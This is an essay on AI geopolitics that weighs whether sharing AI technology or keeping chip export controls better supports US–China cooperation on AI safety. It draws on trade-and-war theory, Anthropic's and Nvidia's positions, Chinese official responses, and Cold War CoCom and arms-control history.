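Copeland's main case is Japan. From the 1880s to 1930, Japan grew by trading with the other great powers. The United States raised tariffs in 1930, and Britain and France turned to trading within closed blocs. Japan tried to secure its own resources in China and elsewhere in Asia, which made it look more aggressive and led to further restrictions. In 1941 the United States stopped selling Japan oil. Japan's leaders thought the country might eventually recover from the loss, but that the United States and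 the Soviet Union would have pulled further ahead by then. After three rounds of diplomacy failed, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

The strongest criticism is that restoring the oil would not have brought peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the Japanese government decided on 2 July to advance into Southeast Asia, and that the embargo came only after the advance began on 24 July. Patrick Shea, another of the reviewers, argues that with a deal Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union instead. Copeland agrees, and in his account Roosevelt kept the embargo because Japan would have used American oil for that attack while the Soviet Union was already fighting Germany for survival. Sharing benefits can calm a government that mainly fears decline, but it can also supply one that wants to expand, and outsiders may not know which kind they are dealing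 with.

Monteiro and Debs also complain that Copeland does not explain where expectations come from. In their own model, a strong state can take part of whatever a weaker one produces and cannot credibly promise to stop. The weaker state keeps roughly the share it could secure by threatening war, so it invests too little. For illustration, suppose that investing I produces 2√I. A state that kept everything would invest 1 and produce 2, a net gain of 1. A state that keeps a quarter invests only 0.0625 and produces 0.5, so the two countries together gain only 0.44 and peace wastes 0.56. If they would lose less from war than the waste it would end, no peaceful bargain is better for both than war, and the weaker state may fight even though it will probably lose.

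Fear of exploitation by a stronger country may help explain why Japan attacked the United States in 1941. The usual theories predict that a rising state will delay war, yet Japan attacked after its economy had grown from 15 percent of the size of the American one in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940. *An Economic Theory of War* suggests that fixed rules can reduce this fear, because institutions that make it harder to single out one country also make it easier to believe that the strong will not exploit the weak. An AI agreement with set terms of access might therefore reassure Beijing more than a generous licence that Washington can cancel.

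Dependence can also increase the risk of conflict. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* argues that a state that relies on strategic imports may strike first because it fears a blockade. Lehmann (2009) argues that American policy created Japan's dependence on American oil and that Washington then deliberately used it. Beijing might see revocable access to American AI the same way. *The paradox of wartime commerce* (Grinberg 2026) points out that trade doesn't always stop when fighting starts, so shared benefits may also restrain governments less than liberals expect.

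Copeland applied his theory to Taiwan in August 2022. Taiwan made more than 90 percent of China's high-end chips, and he warned that Beijing might invade if it expected Washington to cut off the supply. Two months later the United States imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips. China has not invaded, which is some evidence against the more alarming predictions. But this was not a clean test of the theory, because China could still buy many less advanced chips and an invasion might have destroyed the factories it wanted.

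### Deals that help one side more

Two governments can fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states judge an agreement partly by how much more their partner gets. If a deal gives a state V and its partner W, the state values it at V − k(W − V), where k measures how much the state cares about the difference.

Suppose an AI deal is worth 3 to the United States, because it makes Chinese AI safer, and 5 to China, which gets the same safety plus American technology. If Washington subtracts k for every point by which China's gain exceeds its own, it values the deal at 3 − 2k and refuses if k is above 1.5. If a smaller transfer lowers China's gain to 4, Washington refuses only if k is above 3. The side sharing the benefits may therefore be the more reluctant one, because a generous offer helps its rival catch up. Copeland concedes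 that open trade can have this effect. In the roundtable of McAllister and colleagues, the reviewer Richard Maass asks why any state would accept such a loss. Copeland answers that the stronger state gets influence over the weaker one's behaviour, which he thinks explains why the United States kept trading with China as China grew.

Two well-known replies to Grieco appeared in 1991. Duncan Snidal argued that concern about relative gains fades quickly as the number of states grows, because a state can offset a loss to one partner with gains against others. His argument doesn't help much with AI, since two countries build nearly all the leading systems. Robert Powell argued that relative gains matter when the partner could turn them into a military threat and war would do little enough damage to be worth fighting. That is more encouraging, since war between nuclear powers would be disastrous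 for both. But if either government came to believe that AI could protect it from nuclear retaliation, war might look less damaging and concern about relative gains would return.

On Powell's account, a lot depends on whether China could divert shared AI to military use. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the armed forces. That claim is sweeping, and even if it is true, an army can use a model that civilians built. The article also argues that Chinese firms with military ties would never send sensitive data to foreign cloud services. This claim is more useful because it gives a reason to offer remote access instead of chips.

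Sharing only narrow models reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Dennis and colleagues think it might be possible to share AI without the abilities that matter most for national security, but they think this would be difficult and could leave little of value to share. Sharing even defensive technology, such as much better missile defences, could upset nuclear deterrence, because a country that has them has less to fear from retaliation. Models for spotting disease outbreaks or repairing insecure software seem safer, although a tool that finds software flaws can also help attackers.

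### Who benefits and who decides

If American AI brought China a cheap cancer drug, millions of patients would benefit, but the Politburo would decide whether to limit frontier AI. Fordham raises this problem for theories of trade in general. The gains go mainly to private firms and individuals, so leaders need a reason to act on them. They may have one if trade strengthens the national economy, the army or the country's influence abroad, or if the people who profit have political power.

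In China, the first of these routes is the most plausible for civilian benefits. Copeland argues that Xi Jinping needs rising living standards to keep one-party rule legitimate. That would give him a reason to value a drug or a productivity gain, but the reason may be too weak for him to accept limits on a technology he considers vital to security. The army route would give him a stronger reason, but it is the route Washington wants to block.

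One response is to offer China's leaders something they value directly. Washington could promise not to use AI to stir up dissent in China, or not to build certain offensive systems. It could even give assurances about how individual Party leaders would be treated. Washington could make these promises without giving China any technology, so they largely avoid the risk that China would divert shared technology to military use. But they are hard to verify, and some would be unpopular in the United States.

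American domestic politics is also an obstacle. Taxpayers and companies bear the cost of sharing, while the main benefit, a lower risk of disaster, is invisible. Dennis and colleagues expect governments to resist sharing most when AI matters most strategically, which may be when an agreement would be most valuable.

### When the argument holds

Sharing is most likely to support cooperation if Beijing fears American domination more than it wants to expand. The offer has to include something that China's leaders want and cannot soon buy or build, and that has little enough military use for Washington to be willing to share it. Both sides must be able to tell whether China is restraining its own AI programme. The exchange has to begin while China can still resume that programme, and proceed in steps small enough that neither side loses much if the other stops.

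These conditions are easier to meet for a modest trade than for a grand bargain. China might accept an inspected limit on one dangerous use of AI in return for steady access to narrow medical or defensive models. A deal in which China gave up its frontier programme would probably require the United States to share power, which is the concession it has most reason to refuse. A promise to share power later would also be the hardest for China to believe.

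## The case that restricting technology supports cooperation

Supporters of restriction want Washington to negotiate with Beijing from a large lead, and to protect that lead by withholding chips. They often run together four separate arguments:

- A longer lead gives American developers time for safety work.
- Washington can trade the controls away for Chinese concessions.
- When fewer states can build frontier models, an agreement is easier to reach and to check.
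- A rival that expects to lose has more reason to settle.

Only the last three are about getting China to agree to anything.

### What Amodei and Anthropic propose

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known advocate of this position. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and some people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth roughly $1 billion. He argued that smugglers might hide a trade of that size but could hardly hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion. He thought that if China got millions of chips anyway, it could take a commanding lead by directing more of its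 talent and industry to military uses.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that safety talks with China are most promising when the United States has a large lead. It estimates that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would release models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

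By September 2026 Amodei also wanted American companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The export controls would stay in place throughout. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, described the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

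In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei says that he does not want to keep AI's benefits from China. He says everyone should be able to benefit from AI, including in science and medicine, and that the goal is to prevent China from gaining military dominance. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. A hospital in Shanghai could buy a drug that Claude helped design, but could not use Claude to analyze its own research data. Sharing AI's benefits is compatible with restricting access to it if the benefits arrive as finished products, but Amodei does not suggest in the footnote how to deliver them.

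Anthropic would also gain commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, advertises a potential market of $30 trillion and is winning the AI race. That is a good reason to check its claims against other sources. Kyle Chan, in testimony to Congress in April 2026, agreed that Chinese laboratories are short of compute, but he blamed limited capital as well as export controls, so the controls explain only part of the lead.

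### Time for safety work

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Suppose American developers are 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers are 30 months from it. The Americans can then spend an extra six months on safety. If controls slow Chinese progress by a third, China needs 45 months, and the Americans can take an extra 21.

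Whether that is enough depends on how hard the safety problems are. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. The United States would try to slow China down only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

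American companies might not use a longer lead over China to work on safety, because it would not reduce the competition between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Amodei's second step is meant to address that competition, but he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The government may be reluctant to give it. The day after his essay appeared, President Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

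A lead in AI could help cooperation indirectly, even though safety work that one country does alone is not cooperation. A country that is well ahead can more safely take the first step, for example by pausing AI development for three months while it waits to see whether its rival will do the same.

### Controls as something to trade

Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. The controls themselves provide leverage only if Beijing believes that Washington would lift them in return for a concession. Suppose the controls do China 10 units of harm, and the concession Washington wants, perhaps inspections of China's data centres, would do it 6. China should agree only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance that Washington will then lift the controls.

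In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that a government is more reluctant to concede to sanctions when it expects many future disputes with the country imposing them, because giving in would strengthen an opponent and invite more demands. Suppose that, without these worries, China would lose 6 by conceding and gain 10 if Washington then lifted the controls. If the worries add 3 to the loss, China would need to be 90 percent sure that Washington would lift the controls. If they add 5, the loss is 11 and China would refuse even if it were certain. Drezner found that governments do concede less when they expect future conflict. The same expectation makes the other side more willing to impose sanctions, since it cares more about its rival's losses, so countries use sanctions most readily where they achieve the least.

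Chip controls are harder to trade away than ordinary sanctions. A government that bans a rival's fruit exports to win a concession usually has no other reason to want the ban, but Washington wants to deny China advanced chips whether or not this produces a deal. If American officials believe that millions of chips would let China dominate democracies militarily, few Chinese promises about safety would persuade them to lift the controls. An offer to lift the controls is therefore less believable when the security case for them is stronger.

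In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, not for safety measures. Chinese officials could conclude that the controls are negotiable and that waiting for a better commercial offer is preferable to accepting inspections.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and AI's economic benefits among its members and deny chips to adversaries. A country could regain access by joining, since the coalition would gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. One of those standards is to reject AI-powered repression. Beijing would probably see this as a demand to change how the Communist Party rules, and so find it harder to accept than any limit on frontier models.

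Washington could also threaten new restrictions instead of offering to lift old ones. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to a mutual deal. If China complies with such a threat, Washington gives up nothing it already has. But China has to believe that Washington will not impose the restrictions anyway after a deal, and Drezner's finding also applies to threats.

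### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argue that selling chips to China would give the United States more influence. AI developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and switching to another is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's products, Huawei loses customers and the revenue it would spend on better chips. Continued sales would also let Washington threaten to cut off supplies later.

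This argument serves Nvidia's interests, just as the opposite argument serves Anthropic's. Huang has valued the Chinese AI chip market at about $50 billion. Nvidia profits from each sale and would lose customers if Huawei caught up.

The main weakness of the dependence argument is that Beijing can see what Washington hopes to achieve. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese officials soon began discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, the chip in question. Anthropic also points out that Beijing began its main programmes for chip self-sufficiency years before the controls, so sales would probably not persuade it to stop. On the other hand, *2028* cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that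 is right, China will depend on foreign chips for some time, but Huawei would not catch up soon even without American sales.

Chips add to China's capability as soon as it installs them, while the influence the United States gains from China's dependence builds over years. If Washington cuts off supplies, China keeps the chips it has already bought. The threat of a cutoff therefore works best if Chinese companies constantly need newer chips and Beijing expects the supply to continue for as long as it behaves well. Several years of changing American rules have given Beijing little reason to expect that.

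### Fewer states to bring into an agreement

An agreement is more likely to fail when it has more members. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, a two-member agreement holds 81 percent of the time and a five-member agreement 59 percent. Inspectors also have fewer sites to visit when only a few countries have enough chips to train a frontier model. These are good reasons to limit how many third countries can compete at the frontier, and China might well want the same.

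Reducing the number of countries that must agree on frontier models is a weaker reason to restrict China than to restrict other countries. China already builds some of the world's best models, so controls are more likely to delay its progress than to stop it from building frontier models. If controls did stop it, the United States would not need an agreement with China on those models, but it would have achieved this through dominance rather than cooperation. It would still need to persuade China to cooperate on other dangers, such as the misuse of older models.

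Restriction can also make compliance harder to check. A Chinese company that buys chips openly leaves invoices and delivery records. One that smuggles chips or rents them through a foreign intermediary has a reason to hide them, and its government has little reason to help find them. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In 2025, Amodei used $1 billion as his example of what smugglers could hide, and said much larger flows would be hard to conceal. The alleged diversion was two and a half times his example, but prosecutors found the servers' trail, which gives his view some support.

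The two governments could ease this problem by agreeing that companies may declare smuggled chips without penalty. But the controls would then have failed to keep those chips from China, and Washington would have to decide that knowing where they are matters more than denying them to China.

### A rival that expects to lose

If controls make a Chinese victory less likely, Beijing gives up less by agreeing not to race. In the earlier example, China had a 20 percent chance of winning a race that had a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster. If victory is worth 1, racing is worth 0.16 to China and 0.64 to the United States. Suppose the two countries can divide the full value of 1 if both hold back. China should then accept any share above 0.16, and the United States should be willing to give China up to 0.36.

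If tighter controls cut China's chance of winning to 5 percent, racing would be worth only 0.04 to China, so China would settle for much less. But racing would be worth 0.76 to the United States, which would give up at most 0.24.

| China's chance of winning | Least China would accept | Most the US would give | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 5 percent | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

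The range of deals both sides would accept is equally wide in both cases, because it comes entirely from avoiding the 20 percent chance of disaster. In this simple model, restriction gets the United States better terms without making an agreement any more likely. Supporters of restriction tend to overlook that a stronger United States would offer less, even though they notice that a weaker China would accept less.

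A larger lead can make a deal possible if the two sides disagree about who is winning. Suppose China puts its chance of winning at 50 percent and the United States puts its own at 80 percent. China then wants at least 0.40 of what there is to divide and the United States at least 0.64, which adds up to more than the whole. If controls made the American lead so obvious that China lowered its estimate to 20 percent, a deal would be possible again. In practice, controls could either narrow or widen the disagreement, since they also encourage Chinese laboratories to hide how much compute they have, and Washington may then misjudge them.

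The calculation also assumes that China's only alternative to a deal is to keep racing. Suppose China could attack Taiwan's chip factories or sabotage American data centres, and that this was worth 0.10 to it. It would still prefer to race if it had a 20 percent chance of winning, but at 5 percent it would prefer to attack, and a settlement would have to offer it more than 0.10. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Before that point, a country that is behind might also take more risks with its own AI systems, as in the race model of Stafford and colleagues.

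A narrow agreement may avoid some of these problems, because neither side has to concede the whole race. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) wanted the United States to tell Beijing that it would outcompete China commercially and militarily, but he was open to talks on superintelligence alone. He thought a deal might be possible if the two countries could verify compliance. He reasoned that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, only survive it. That argument relies on a shared danger, and it would hold whether or not the United States was far ahead.

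### Whether self-improving AI would settle the contest

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Huang is about how much a lead of a year or two is worth. According to The Cairo Review, the controls rest on a belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) wins the whole contest. Amodei made a more cautious claim in 2025, writing that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. By September 2026 he thought this process had been speeding up progress since roughly that summer.

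A constant delay can become a large gap in capability if AI progress speeds up. Suppose China stays six months behind the United States. If AI capability doubles every six months, US systems are always twice as capable. If AI systems that do AI research shorten the doubling time to one month, the same delay makes US systems 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, because capability has no agreed unit. Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

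Bauschard doubts that better models would turn into military dominance so quickly. A country that wants AI-driven drones also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and China is strong in manufacturing. Anthropic partly agrees in *2028*, which rejects the idea that one side will reach a point where it has won for good and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. China might also steal an American model or copy some of its abilities through distillation, which would shorten the delay.

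If self-improvement produces a decisive lead, selling chips to gain future influence is a mistake. The chips would help China during the few years that matter, and the threat to cut them off would come too late. If progress is more gradual, China has time to become dependent on the chips, and a few months' advantage in models is worth less. Huang's argument is then more plausible, though it still requires Beijing to keep buying.

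The commitment problem is also worst if the lead is decisive. That assumption best justifies restriction, but if it is true, Beijing has the most to fear from restriction and the least reason to trust American promises.

### Beijing's response

In September 2026, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions and, separately, to Amodei's essay. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common practice and said the accusations proved that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry offered constructive talks based on equality and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The Chinese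 text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), also criticises American AI companies whose terms of use exclude whole regions.

Amodei's essay came out on 12 September. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the commerce ministry's remark about hegemony as a response to the essay, but the ministry had made nearly the same remark three days before the essay came out. The clearest official response came on 14 September, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance.

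The state-run Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Its news report *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that his measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, tells the paper that Amodei contradicts himself by asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society made a similar point to Castillo and Chan, saying that from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute.

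These statements show that Beijing resents the controls, but they are weak evidence of what it would accept in private. A government that wants the controls lifted has good reason to say they prevent cooperation, even if it would negotiate anyway. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and offered talks in the same statement.

Amodei has not changed his position. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China" but denied wanting an AI Cold War. In November he called for maintaining export controls, and in a footnote to that sentence he welcomed the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for AI incidents.

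## US–Soviet arms control while the West withheld technology

Amodei wants Washington to keep its export controls in place while it talks to Beijing about safety. The United States did something similar for most of the Cold War. It and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet Union through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994. During that period, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their long-range missiles and missile defences, and later to destroy an entire class of missile. Withholding technology did not prevent arms control, but these agreements don't show that it helped.

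### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists 17 members by 1990: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. No treaty bound them. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" that the founders probably never wrote down.

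The members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which contained goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They agreed not to sell some of these goods at all and to sell others only in limited quantities. They could sell the rest if they kept track of how the buyer used them.

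A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception. Its government took the request to a weekly committee meeting in Paris, where any member could veto it. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of them. But American companies also made about half of all requests in the 1970s, partly because they led the world in computers. Vetoes had no legal force. Governments formally overrode them about a dozen times in 30 years, and more often they kept awkward cases away from the committee.

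At first Washington could use aid as leverage over Western Europe. In 1949 American aid to the region was almost $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under a US law, countries that sold embargoed goods risked losing their aid, but Washington never ended aid for that reason.

The controls reduced US sales to other Western countries more than sales to the Communist bloc. Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, put the total loss to the US economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to the Communist bloc for $1.4 billion. Western customers bought elsewhere because American licensing was slower and stricter than that of the allies.

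Finan thought the estimate was low because it left out long-term effects. Richard Perle, whose office at the Pentagon oversaw the controls, denounced the study containing the estimate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Such figures may be too high, because a country that loses a sale loses only the gain from trading, which is usually a fraction of the price (Congressional Research Service, 2000). The Pentagon, which had a stake in the argument, as did the other side, estimated in 1985 that countering Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defence budgets between $20 billion and $50 billion a year, as the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* reports.

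### What it did to Soviet technology

The Soviet Union obtained much of what CoCom tried to deny it. The best evidence is the Farewell papers, Soviet intelligence documents that reached the West in the early 1980s. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, they show that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 specific requests from industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items were under Western export control.

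Soviet industry was much worse at using technology than Soviet intelligence was at getting it. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, Western companies were using newer technology. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, describes Soviet chemical plant managers who made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands, three turns and the direction.

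This makes it hard to say how much of the gap CoCom caused. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates cover slightly different fields, but they are so far apart for the 1970s that neither deserves much confidence.

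Historians also disagree about how much effect the controls had. Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats his study of Soviet technology imports as authoritative. A master's thesis, *Minding the Gap*, argues that the controls and the Soviet response to them together widened the gap in computing. The Hoover Institution reports that even studies designed to look for an effect found no substantial evidence of one. The American Foreign Service Association's article sees indirect evidence of an effect in how hard Moscow lobbied against the controls. That lobbying suggests the controls hurt, but a government might also lobby against a policy because it is insulting or raises its costs.

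CoCom probably delayed the Soviet Union by a few years in some fields, but the Soviet economic system probably did more damage. *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns against expecting the same from China, whose companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it.

The most notorious breach of CoCom's export controls came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Each member that cheated gave the others a reason to do the same. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment, and France later defended those sales partly on the grounds that CoCom "did not work very well".

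Congress punished both firms with trade sanctions, and several members smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines were installed, so the machines may not have been the only cause. That December, while the allies were still quarrelling over the affair, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the most far-reaching arms agreement of the Cold War up to that point.

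### The treaties and their likely causes

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side had sent inspectors to the other's bases.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two earlier agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a later protocol reduced the limit to one.

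The record does not show that US–Soviet arms control agreements were most common when Western technology controls were tightest, the pattern we would expect if withholding technology made Moscow more willing to agree.

| Years | Western controls | US–Soviet arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–53 | Embargo list grows from 86 items to 285 | None |
| 1954–62 | List falls to 118 items by July 1958 | Informal pause in nuclear testing, 1958–61 |
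| 1963–71 | Narrow embargo with few exceptions | Emergency hotline and partial test ban, 1963 |
| 1972–79 | Exceptions worth $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977 | SALT and ABM agreements, 1972; second SALT treaty signed, 1979 |
| 1980–87 | United States tightens controls after the invasion of Afghanistan | INF Treaty, 1987 |

The United States and the Soviet Union reached no arms control agreements when technology controls were strictest, and they signed the 1972 agreements as trade was opening up. But they signed the INF Treaty when controls were tight again. The table also cannot show whether trade led to treaties or treaties led to trade, since better relations encouraged both. It rules out only the strong claims that technology controls make arms control impossible or reliably bring it about.

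Parity better explains the timing of SALT. In the early 1960s the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. By 1972 Moscow had about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, counting those under construction, compared with 1,054 for the United States. Neither government could expect to get far enough ahead to escape retaliation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a similar argument that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. This counts against the view that a large lead is the best negotiating position. Parity does not explain the INF Treaty, though, in which Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington.

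Satellites made SALT possible without inspectors. The two sides agreed to check compliance with their own "national technical means" and not to interfere with each other's. SALT limited silos and submarine launch tubes rather than warheads partly because satellites could not count warheads. But both countries had spy satellites by the early 1960s, so satellites explain the scope of the agreements better than their timing.

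Economic strain is a better explanation for the 1980s. Soviet growth had slowed, the price of oil collapsed in 1986, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military. CoCom's export controls may have added to the strain, but if the Soviet economy's own inefficiency mattered more, they explain only a small part of his change in policy.

The ABM Treaty better supports the case for restriction. The United States was ahead in missile defence technology, and the Nixon administration argued that building a system would give it something to bargain with. Moscow, which had once defended its right to build such systems, agreed to limits. The American lead helped produce this agreement, but the leverage came from a weapon that Washington was willing to give up. The United States also led in missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and it kept these out of the 1972 deal. The Soviet Union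 deployed its own within a few years, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads, so the American lead faded anyway.

### Computers with inspectors

Washington sometimes eased technology controls to improve relations with Moscow. *Safeguarding Détente* (Daniels, 2022) uses government records to reconstruct the clearest case, the sale of powerful computers. Détente was the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the late 1960s and 1970s. In 1970 the Soviet Union built about 800 computers, while American companies built 16,000. Moscow badly wanted Western machines, which could run a factory but also help design a nuclear weapon.

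In May 1971 Nixon agreed to let a British company sell two computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The sale came with conditions that became standard for large machines:

- Western specialists could enter the computer room and report on what they saw, and for some machines they lived on site for years.
- The computer kept a record of its calculations, which American intelligence could analyse.
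- The seller limited the stock of spare parts, so that a computer would eventually break down without Western help.

Moscow accepted these terms without protest. It had long refused to let international nuclear inspectors into the country and, according to Daniels, first admitted them in 1986. It was apparently willing to admit foreigners in return for something it wanted and could not make itself. This is some of the better evidence that offering access to technology can secure verification, although the inspectors checked only how the computers were used, not Soviet weapons.

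The arrangement weakened along with détente. In 1971 an American expert panel had concluded that Moscow would not find it worthwhile to secretly divert less than about a quarter of a computer's capacity. In 1977 Washington blocked the sale of a Cyber 76 computer to the Soviet weather service because nobody could detect military calculations lasting a tenth of a second. The manufacturer, Control Data, replied that the Soviets would have to run 12,000 such calculations a day to steal ten hours of computing a month. By comparison, one American nuclear laboratory used 350 hours a month.

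Daniels attributes the refusal to the worsening political climate, and the company's calculations support that view. But the Cyber 76 was also about 16 times as powerful as the largest computer the United States had previously approved, for the Kama River truck factory. A quarter of its capacity would have matched about four Kama computers, so the old rule had become too generous.

Inspectors could not prevent every military benefit. They made sure that the Kama computer was used for making trucks, but Soviet units drove Kama trucks into Afghanistan in 1979. The Nixon administration had also approved the sale of American machines for grinding precision ball bearings. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says these machines probably helped the Soviet Union make its missiles more accurate. SALT did not limit missile accuracy. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* argues that such cooperation also created opportunities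 for theft.

### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods the same tariffs as those of most other countries. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then attached a condition to the trade bill that denied the lower tariffs and American government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Jackson and Vanik were mainly concerned about Soviet Jews, nearly 35,000 of whom Moscow allowed to leave in 1973.

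Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, negotiated private understandings about emigration, and Jackson announced them as a Soviet concession. Moscow denied making any such promise. When the bill became law in January 1975, the Soviet government withdrew from the trade agreement, and only about 13,000 Jews left the Soviet Union that year. A separate limit of $300 million on new export credits over four years had also made the agreement much less valuable to Moscow, so the emigration clause was probably not the only reason the Soviets withdrew.

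The amendment damaged détente but did not end arms control. The two countries signed a second SALT treaty in June 1979, and Jewish emigration rose above 51,000 that year with the amendment still in force. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December did far more harm, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

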